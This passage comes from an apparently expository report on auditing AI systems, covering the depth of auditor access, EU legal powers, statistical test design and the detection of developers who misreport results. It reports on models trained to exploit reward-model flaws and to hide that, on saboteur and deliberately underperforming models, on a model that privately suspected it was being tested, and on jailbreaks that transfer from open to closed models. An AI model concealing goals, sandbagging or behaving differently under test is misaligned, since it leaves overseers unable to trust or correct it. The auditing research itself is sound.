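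This is the most dangerous form of access to the trained model for the developer, because an evaluator might be able to recover some of the weights. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. An agreement on access should therefore list the permitted operations instead of relying on labels like "white-box" or "grey-box".

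### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor needs at least black-box access, since only the trained model provides conclusive evidence of how the system behaves. They also think it has practical advantages over deeper access. A regulator can use the same black-box test on many companies without rewriting it whenever a developer changes its architecture. Such tests are also cheap to repeat and take less technical skill. Cen and colleagues had earlier called black-box access "more than enough" in many cases.

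Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods can show that a system has a failure, but can't show that it has none. Auditors testing a language model this way have to guess which inputs matter. Black-box methods have been unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for a particular behavior). Some of the most effective attacks on closed models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, began as white-box attacks on open ones. Researchers used an open model's internals to construct prompts that also worked on the closed models.

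The two positions suit different criteria. Seeing the weights would add little to what queries show about the selection rates in New York's hiring law. But an auditor who wants to conclude that a system's worst output stays within a limit needs some reason to trust its behavior on inputs nobody tested. The model's ability to withstand gradient attacks and fine-tuning is a better reason than its ability to withstand a list of prompts.

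To check criteria about how the developer built the system, an auditor needs what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests. Cen and Alur accept that auditors often need more than queries, but they disagree with Casper and colleagues about how readily to grant it. Cen and Alur consider full access to the training process often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny.

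European law sometimes requires explanations of individual decisions, and it is harder to say what access these need. Auditors without access to a model often build a second model that mimics the first and explain that instead. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) show in *Rule of Thumb* that a company can contest the result, because a different mimic gives a different explanation. They instead use past decisions to estimate how much each fact about a person helps to predict what the system will decide. This takes no further queries, while two common methods, SHAP and LIME, use 500 and 5,000 queries per decision by default.

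A fact can predict a decision without causing it. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes data set, age lowered the predicted risk according to the new method but raised it according to SHAP. The methods measure different things, so neither is necessarily wrong. Still, an auditor deciding whether the person's age counted against them needs to know which measure applies under the law.

Recent language models cast doubt on Cen and Alur's further claim that an AI system is guaranteed to respond in an audit as it would in practice, unlike human recruiters, who can misreport their preferences to an auditor. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into readable text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the translations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote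 this down. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share them. This doesn't prove that Claude behaved differently in the test, but an auditor who saw only its outputs would have missed the suspicion.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well auditors could find something a model was hiding. They trained a language model on invented documents about some fifty supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One of these flaws was a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit the flaws and conceal doing so. Four teams that knew nothing of this training then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

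Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into patterns that a person can label. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. Four teams are a small sample, and because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show which mattered more.

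Later versions of the game replaced the people with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the first, from July 2025. Another, in May 2026, focused on the tool that translates activations into text.

| Date | Auditor | Access beyond queries | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Three human teams | Weights and training data | All three |
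| March 2025 | One human team | None | No |
| July 2025 | One AI agent | Interpretability tools and training data | 13% of attempts |
| July 2025 | Many AI agents, findings pooled | Interpretability tools and training data | 42% of attempts |
| May 2026 | AI agent | Interpretability tools, including the new translator | 12–15% of attempts |
| May 2026 | AI agent | Interpretability tools without the translator | Under 3% of attempts |

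The agents needed to read the data as well as the activations. In July 2025, the most important tools for winning were interpretability tools and a program that searched the training data. According to Anthropic, the older interpretability tools worked by helping the auditor trace odd behavior back to the data that caused it. Without the data, those tools were nearly useless, and even with the new translator, agents won only about one time in seven. The win rates for the two years aren't strictly comparable because the setups differed. Anthropic also developed and tested the 2025 agent on the same game, so that agent's rates may be too high.

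*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how the translator works. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions still contain invented details, so the researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means.

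In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The translations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. An outside auditor could have noticed the Russian answer just by querying the model, but would have needed the training data to confirm the cause.

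Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from an open model. Their version was even harder to audit with queries. Two prompting tricks had drawn out relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original, but they drew out almost none from the replica. The team found a pattern of activity inside the replica that appeared when the model exploited one of the flaws. They didn't run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have understood what the pattern meant.

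But white-box tools are not always the best choice. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was correct. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which did not use the weights, raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many fragments of plain text, which the target continued outside the usual chat format.

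White-box tools made some models easier to audit and others harder. One tool that pushed models toward honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent then investigated them. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These results don't refute the case for white-box access, because the agent often failed to use its evidence. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more skilled auditor might have learned more from the same tool. The best black-box tools also required more control than a chat window offers, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply or removing the chat format. An auditor limited to queries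 should ask for those controls by name.

An auditor's success probably depends as much on how well the model conceals its behavior as on the auditor's access. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

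### Three levels of access

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each adding to the one before, and match them to standards the Code mentions. Their proposal is for capability evaluations, but a compliance auditor needs the same access whenever a criterion depends on what a model can do.

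| Level | Model access | Main information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safety training, filters switched off | Model specification, system prompt, performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Adds output probabilities and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Adds the methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
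| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and custom forms of fine-tuning | Adds full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Even AL1 gives an evaluator much more access than a customer gets. If a model refuses a dangerous request, an evaluator who can switch off the filters and use a version without safety training can find out whether the model is able to carry it out.

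Developers have often given evaluators much less time. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators can usually find only obvious problems in such a short period, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Evaluators can also receive just as little information. OpenAI once assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which gave METR some context but no way to check those results.

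Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now. However, the match with the Code is their own interpretation, and they caution that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply with the Code. The levels also bundle items that a compliance auditor may need separately. To check a promise about training data, the auditor needs the breakdown that comes with AL3 but does not need gradients. The proposal allows for this by letting companies combine items from different levels.

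### What European authorities can demand

An auditor working under a voluntary code can ask for access, but the AI Act and the Digital Services Act give some authorities the power to demand it. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, a national market surveillance authority can require full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted tests based on the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. A notified body can also obtain the trained model and its parameters, again as a last resort. These powers will have little effect until the postponed high-risk duties begin to apply.

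For general-purpose models, Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Starting with data and documents makes sense for rules about how a provider built a system, but it works poorly for rules about behavior, where queries would be more informative. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying over the draft Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for performance alone, because code without the weights isn't enough to determine how a system behaves. But it doesn't apply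 to requirements on design and testing.

The Digital Services Act gives hired auditors the most direct help. Under Article 37, a platform must give them access to all relevant data and to its premises, and answer their questions. Regulators can require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, and the Commission can order access to the algorithms themselves. Approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks.

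Under the European approach, if a researcher's request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask for a change but has to propose another way of providing the data, so the researcher still gets some evidence. California's privacy law protects companies more. Nothing in its section on risk assessments, as quoted by Cen and Alur, requires a business "to divulge trade secrets."

### Trade secrets and security

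Developers who object to deeper access worry about several dangers, and no single safeguard deals with all of them. The most obvious danger is that someone could copy the weights. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto" white-box access, in which auditors run white-box tests remotely while the model stays on the developer's servers. Some risk remains, because an auditor could reconstruct parts of the model from some results, such as weights multiplied by activations. The developer therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and Casper and colleagues want a process for adjudicating those objections. If the developer had the final say, it could block an inconvenient test by calling it a security risk.

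Auditors could also examine the model in secure rooms at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. Illinois allows on-site reviews and limits on note-taking, which also protect secrets, but the limits make it harder for auditors to document what they find.

An auditor who inspects a system in a locked room can still remember what they saw, and one who works for several developers might carry useful ideas from one to another. Financial auditors face the same problem, which confidentiality agreements, professional standards and conflict-of-interest rules help to contain. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. But without a legal regime to back confidentiality agreements, they are less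 sure that the agreements would bind outside auditors as effectively as employees.

A version of the model without safety training could also help a dishonest evaluator plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything the evaluator does, and access only to what each evaluator's role requires. All of this takes staff time, so they suggest each company appoint one person to coordinate the work.

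A more protective option is for auditors to develop their tests on mock versions of the model and data, then send the tests to the developer to run on the real ones. The auditors never handle the real model, but they have to trust that the developer ran the tests properly. Cryptographic tools might reduce the need for trust, though Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become more efficient before auditors can use them reliably at scale.

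OpenAI and Anthropic have already shared sensitive material with British and American government institutes, including several versions of their safeguards, design details, known vulnerabilities and the scores their filters produced. This is good evidence that developers can manage AL2-style access with trusted evaluators. The evidence for white-box access is weaker. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried it on a closed model, so they based their expectation that the risks are manageable mainly on experience in other industries.

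## Deciding how many tests to run

Once a developer grants access, the auditor has to decide how many queries are needed to support a verdict. The number depends mostly on how rare a violation the auditor needs to rule out, or on how close the system is to its limit. The cost of the audit depends more on who has to judge the answers.

### When the auditor finds no violations

Suppose a specification allows a chatbot to give dangerous instructions in at most a share r of its answers to a defined set of prompts. If the true violation rate is r and the queries are independent, one query shows no violation with probability 1 − r, and n queries show none with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. An auditor who will accept at most a 5% chance of missing the problem needs

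(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

For a violation rate of 1%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, so the auditor needs 299 queries. If all 299 answers comply, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. The burden of proof is on the developer, because the auditor assumes the rate is at least 1% until the tests show otherwise. When the rate r is small, the number of queries n is close to 3/r, which statisticians call the rule of three.

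The table prices the grading at an illustrative $5 of expert time per answer.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean answers needed | Grading cost | Chance that 520 queries miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | About $1,500 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About $15,000 | 59% |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About $15 million | 99.9% |

A failure that occurs once in a million queries is still worth ruling out, because a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day would fail this way a thousand times a day. A program can feasibly send 3 million queries, but an auditor can't feasibly pay experts to read all the answers.

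*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the zero-failure bound to papers from 1934 and 1983, and cites a 1993 paper for the point that proving very small failure rates by testing takes very many trials. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the bound to eight widely used sets of safety test prompts. Seven are long enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but even the longest, with 2,100 prompts, can't rule out 0.1%. The 520 queries in the table match the length of AdvBench, a popular set. A developer whose model completes all 520 without a violation can claim a violation rate below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

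A clean result is also hard for a compliant developer to get. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of at least one violation in 299 queries. A chatbot needs a true rate below about 0.017% to have a 95% chance of passing. The auditor can decide in advance to allow one violation, but then needs 473 queries for the same confidence, and the chance of passing for the chatbot with the 0.5% rate rises only from 22% to 32%.

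A 5% error rate isn't always right either. Kaur derives the standard of evidence from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to have a violation rate of 1% or 0.5%, and considers releasing the worse model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a clean result has to be 100 times less likely from the worse model than from the better one, which takes 915 queries. If the two rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes about 92,000.

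### Measuring a gap between groups

For a hiring tool, the auditor usually needs to estimate the difference between two selection rates. With n applicants in each group and selection rates p₁ and p₂, the 95% margin of error is

m = 1.96 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so in the worst case

n = 0.5 × (1.96/m)²

Narrowing the margin from 5 percentage points to 1 raises the number of queries needed per group from 769 to 19,208, a factor of about 25. Rates further from one half typically reduce the number only a little. At rates of 40% and 30%, a 5-point margin still takes 692 queries per group.

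The precision the auditor needs depends on how close the tool's gap is to the limit. If the limit is 5 points, a margin of error of a few points is enough to fail a tool whose true gap is 15. But to show that a tool with a true gap of 4 points complies, the auditor needs a margin of about 1 point. Even with 19,208 applicants per group, which gives that margin, the tool would pass only about half the time, because half of all samples would put the estimate above 4 points, and adding the margin would then take it over the limit.

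A program can check whether the tool selected an applicant, so no expert has to grade the answers. The expense comes from finding or inventing 38,416 realistic applications.

### What the formulas assume

Both formulas require a random sample of the inputs the criterion covers, which safety test prompts rarely are. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Finding no violations on such prompts puts no limit on the violation rate in ordinary use, because all the violations could come from inputs the auditor never tried. The prompts may be closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

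The queries also have to be independent. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than a fresh prompt would. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by the "design effect."

1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The auditor's 299 prompts are then worth roughly 88 independent ones, and making up the difference would take more than 1,000. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but the direction of the error is certain.

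What the auditor counts as one test also matters. Kaur cites Anthropic's published report on its model Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Users receive individual answers, but from these figures a reader can estimate only the share of prompts that sometimes draw a harmful one (between 0.33% and 3.09%), not the share of answers that are harmful.

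The two shares can differ widely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 313 harmful requests. When the model chose the most likely next word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. On most of these requests, the model would fail a criterion that forbids any harmful answer, but it might pass one that limits the share of harmful answers.

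The evidence covers only the version that the auditor tested. *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) points out that owners may update a model strategically and undermine what an audit established. Unless the auditor has good reason to think an update did not change the relevant behavior, keeping a 1% claim current takes 299 fresh queries for each new version. If a developer releases a version every month, grading those queries would cost about $18,000 a year.

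### Errors by automated graders

Grading with a language model costs far less per answer than grading with an expert, but even a small error rate in the model matters when violations are rare. If the model wrongly flags 1% of compliant answers, it will flag at least one of 299 about 95% of the time, even if the chatbot never commits a violation. If it misses a fifth of real violations, it will flag only 0.8% of answers when the true violation rate is 1%, and the auditor will need 373 answers with no flags instead of 299.

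An auditor who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a standard formula, which dates from 1978. Applied to violations, it is

corrected rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real violations the grader flags, and specificity is the share of compliant answers it doesn't flag. If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of answers, the corrected violation rate is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 2.3%.

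The auditor has to estimate both error rates from answers that people have labeled, so the accuracy of the correction depends on those labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model as a grader to check whether products that other models recommended were in a catalog. For the film catalog, the researchers had only three labeled examples of items that weren't there, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The grader's error rate was 2.3% on films but 21.8% on Amazon products, so an auditor can't calibrate a grader on one kind of material and use it on another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that its diagnostic checks would not reveal the bias that results when the labeled answers differ from the audited ones.

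Another approach, in *Noisy but Valid* (2026), combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of automated ones and adjusts the pass mark to allow for the automated grader's errors. The auditor could also run a valid test on the expert labels alone, but a small sample can detect only large problems.

When violations are very rare, it makes sense for experts to recheck only the answers the automated grader flags. Suppose the grader wrongly flags one compliant answer in a thousand. Of the 3 million answers needed to test for a one-in-a-million violation, the experts would read about 3,000, and their bill would fall from $15 million to about $15,000. But nobody reads the answers the grader doesn't flag, so the auditor has to know what share of violations it misses. If it misses half, the auditor needs 6 million answers. The auditor can measure the miss rate by planting known violations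 among the answers, though these may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Testing many criteria at once

An auditor who presumes compliance and tests 20 independent criteria, each at a 5% error rate, has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of faulting a fully compliant developer on at least one. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error rate by the number of tests. Running each test at 0.25% brings the chance of any false fail back to about 5% but requires a larger sample. For a gap between two groups, the multiplier in the formula rises from 1.96 to about 3.02, so a 5-point margin takes around 1,830 queries per group instead of 769.

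If the auditor instead presumes non-compliance and requires the developer to pass every test, the auditor doesn't need a correction to limit the overall risk of a false pass. A developer that violates one criterion still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and therefore the audit. However, compliant developers are more likely to fail because they have to pass all 20 tests.

Bonferroni becomes very strict when there are hundreds of groups to compare. The auditor can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of the auditor's findings that are wrong. In the usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the auditor ranks the results from strongest evidence to weakest by p-value (the chance of evidence at least that strong if there were no violation). Each result's limit is its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by the chosen false discovery rate. With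 20 tests and a 10% rate, the limit for the third-strongest result is 3/20 × 0.10 = 0.015. The auditor finds the lowest-ranked result whose p-value is at or below its limit and reports it along with everything ranked above it.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) used a 10% false discovery rate to audit COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They divided 6,781 people into 58 overlapping subgroups by race, gender and age, and flagged subgroups whose members were wrongly labeled high-risk at a rate more than 5 percentage points above average. They use a stricter method to certify that a group is treated acceptably, with bounds that hold for all groups at once, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. Treating false flags as less serious is a reasonable default for a regulator deciding where to investigate,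 but much less so if each flag triggers a fine.

A correction cannot make up for too little data. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) runs a simulation with 1,000 observations spread over 26 groups, or about 38 per group. In the version where individual results have a standard deviation of 1, each group's average has a margin of error of about 0.32, which is already wider than the 0.25 tolerance being tested.

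Testing only a few broad groups avoids this problem but can miss unfair treatment of people who belong to a particular combination of groups. A tool that selects every older man and every younger woman, and nobody else, could select half of all men, half of all women and half of each age group. It would then pass separate tests for sex and age. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites evidence that common techniques for making models fairer often leave such gaps between subgroups. The auditor can't simply test every possible combination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) proves that searching a large family of subgroups for a violation is equivalent to a learning problem that is hard in the worst case, although standard machine-learning methods often work in practice. The practical solution is for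 the specification to name the combinations that matter and for the audit budget to cover testing them.

### Paired inputs

Much of the variation in a sample of applicants has nothing to do with the criterion. If the criterion concerns how a tool reacts to one detail, the auditor can remove most of that variation by submitting each application twice with only that detail changed. The uncertainty then comes only from pairs that receive different decisions. If these make up a share d of all pairs, the auditor needs at most

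n = d × (1.96/m)²

pairs. With d at 10%, a 5-point margin takes 154 pairs, or 308 queries, compared with 1,538 for two separate samples.

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, developed a test of this kind for rules such as "articles giving medical advice must not depend on a user's politics." In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. The auditor invents two users who are identical except for their politics.
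2. The auditor runs the platform's algorithm for each and collects two feeds of N posts.
3. The auditor scores every post on the feature of interest, such as its political slant, and calculates the averages a and a′.
4. The platform fails if (a − a′)²/s² is at least (2/N) × 3.84, where s is the standard deviation of the scores within a feed.

A cutoff of 3.84 gives a false-fail rate that approaches 5% as the feeds get longer. With 100 posts per feed and a standard deviation of 1, the platform fails if the averages differ by 0.28 or more. The full version compares several features at once and needs only black-box access and no real users' data.

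The 5% applies to each pair of users, so an auditor who tests many pairs faces the multiple-testing problem again. Cen and Shah suggest failing the platform only if more than a chosen share of the pairs fail. The test is also easier to pass for a platform with more varied feeds, since doubling s doubles the allowed difference. Cen and Shah welcome this as an incentive to show people more diverse content, but a platform could also use it to keep a larger difference between users. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) adapts the test to compare a user's filtered feed with an unfiltered one, such as posts in chronological order.

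Paired tests detect fewer kinds of disparity than group averages do. If a tool selects fewer women because it marks down career breaks, changing only an applicant's sex will not reveal the disparity. An auditor checking whether the gap in selection rates is within a limit therefore still needs the larger sample.

### Choosing each query from earlier answers

Random sampling spends many queries on cases that barely affect the result. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, instead let the answers so far determine what to ask next. They wanted to know how much better a system ranks inputs from one group than from another. For a hate-speech filter, this means how often it scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, with the two groups' figures then subtracted. The auditor starts with a pool of about 50,000 inputs whose correct labels and groups are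 known, queries a small balanced selection, and repeats three steps:

1. Train two small models that both approximately reproduce the system's answers so far, one with the largest gap between groups that those answers allow and the other with the smallest.
2. Take the range between these two gaps as the range of plausible values for the real system, and stop if it is narrow enough.
3. Otherwise, query the inputs on which the two models disagree most.

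The researchers compared this with ordinary sampling that draws from each group in fixed proportions. They measured how many queries each method needed before its average error over 20 runs fell below a target.

| System | Target error | Ordinary sampling | Adaptive querying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech filter | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech filter | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
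| GPT-4.1-mini guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a filter that the researchers deliberately made very biased. On the commercial model, whose bias was not deliberate, the saving was about fivefold at the strict target and less than a third at the loose one. Ordinary sampling was more accurate on that model for the first 100 or so queries.

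An auditor in the field would also have to decide when to stop testing without knowing the true error, guided only by the range between the two small models. That range contained the true value more than 95% of the time for the hate-speech filter, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small models imitated less well. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the range as a guarantee when the models differ this much.

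The method needs fewer queries but not fewer labels, since it requires a labeled pool from the start. It also takes a lot of computing because it retrains models in every round. It suits an auditor who has a tight limit on queries and can reuse existing labeled data. Like the other designs here, it assumes the developer answers honestly.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A fixed sample wastes queries when the answer is obvious early on. But an auditor who runs an ordinary 5% test after each batch, and stops at the first significant result, risks a false fail each time. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which repeated testing sometimes pushed the false-fail rate above 50%. The auditor can keep the total risk within 5% by allowing 2.5% for the first batch, 1.25% for the second and so on, but this makes the test slow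 to detect real violations.

Chugg and colleagues instead imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently:

1. Before each round, the skeptic picks a stake λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only the results of earlier rounds.
2. The auditor obtains one output from each group, y₀ and y₁, and multiplies the skeptic's money by 1 + λ(y₀ − y₁).
3. If the money reaches $20, the auditor fails the system.

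If the stake is 0.5 and the system selects the man but not the woman, the skeptic's money grows by half. The reverse result halves it, and equal treatment leaves it unchanged. Eight results in the skeptic's favor with none against would turn $1 into more than $25. If the system is fair, the bets make no money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 5%. The auditor can therefore check the results after every query and stop at any time.

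When the specification allows a small gap, the auditor subtracts that gap from each result and runs two bets, one in each direction, each with a target of $40. The number of queries needed to catch a violation grows roughly with the inverse square of its excess over the limit, so half the excess takes about four times as many queries.

In tests on credit, census and insurance data, betting usually detected unfair models sooner than batch testing with the same false-fail rate. When the researchers simulated an update by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, the betting test detected the change and kept its guarantee. But the test can only fail a system, not pass it, so if the system complies, the auditor keeps testing until the budget runs out.

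*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses a test that can also clear a system. After each query, the auditor compares how well the data fit a gap above the limit with how well they fit a gap within it. The audit ends when the evidence for either is strong enough, and it is inconclusive if the queries run out first. The researchers set a limit of 5 points and audited models that predict whether people have high incomes. All three models in the table exceeded the limit.

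| Data and type of gap | True gap | Fixed sample | Correct verdicts | Average sequential sample | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, all people | 17.2 points | 4,000 | 100% | 191 | 100% |
| California census, all people | 9.2 points | 4,000 | 100% | 2,349 | 75% |
| Adult, people with high incomes | 7.5 points | 3,362 | 100% | 2,751 | 20% |

None of the sequential audits in the table wrongly cleared a model. The missing verdicts were all inconclusive. In the last row, an auditor who treats an inconclusive result as compliance would therefore have passed a violating model 80% of the time.

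The first row exaggerates the saving, because a fixed test designed for a 17-point gap would need at most about 420 queries, not 4,000, for an 80% chance of detecting it. The real advantage is that the auditor doesn't have to know the gap in advance to choose a sample size. The last row is unfair in the other direction, because the fixed sample of 3,362 was the whole pool and couldn't give a wrong answer about it. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim exact error rates for their stopping rule, so an auditor who has to defend a finding in court would be safer with the betting test.

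### Making rare failures easier to find

None of these designs helps much with one-in-a-million failures. An auditor with white-box access can do better by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's activations to make a copy that is more likely to give harmful answers. They sample from the copy and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the copy. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a violation.

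This method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. If the 20-fold reduction held at one in a million, the auditor would still have to grade 150,000 answers. Each estimate also applies to only one prompt, and the researchers found that harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

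A skilled attacker's failure can also provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of routine prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a team of testers succeeds 90% of the time against models that have a dangerous ability and 10% of the time against models that don't. One failed attempt by that team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no violation, when the auditor is trying to distinguish a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But the auditor can't assume the 90% success rate. The team has to demonstrate it on a model known to have the ability, and Kaur says almost no laboratory reports doing this. A hundred prompts that each build on the last count as one attempt.

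Where direct testing is too expensive, the auditor can extrapolate from a smaller test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt produces a given behavior, then uses the pattern among the highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries. Its forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. An auditor could use such a forecast to fail a developer's safety claim or to decide where to test further. It gives weaker grounds for passing the claim, because it assumes that the pattern continues among untested prompts.

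## Checking whether the developer's answers can be trusted

An audit's results apply to customers only if the answers come from the system customers use, no matter how many queries the auditor sends. A developer that knows about the audit has a motive to send the auditor better answers than its customers get.

In the best-known example, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that millions of its diesel cars contained software that recognized the official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, so repeating them would have led to the same wrong conclusion. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

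An AI developer misreports when it gives the auditor answers or records that do not reflect the system in use. Researchers call this "fairwashing" when the aim is to look fair. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) cites differences that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. A mismatch alone doesn't prove deceit, since data feeds also break. But according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), current practice requires auditors to notify platforms in advance, so platforms usually have time to prepare.

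A developer could also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. A language model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. A check that catches one of these problems can miss the others.

### Answers that still hold after the model changes

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers a developer that changes its model after the audit. It assumes that the auditor knows the family of models, H, that the developer might use. It also assumes that any later model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, since the auditor could otherwise expose the change by repeating the queries.

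Let μ(h) be the property of interest for a model h, such as the gap between men's and women's selection rates, and let μ̂ be the auditor's estimate of it. An audit with the set of queries S is manipulation-proof to within ε if

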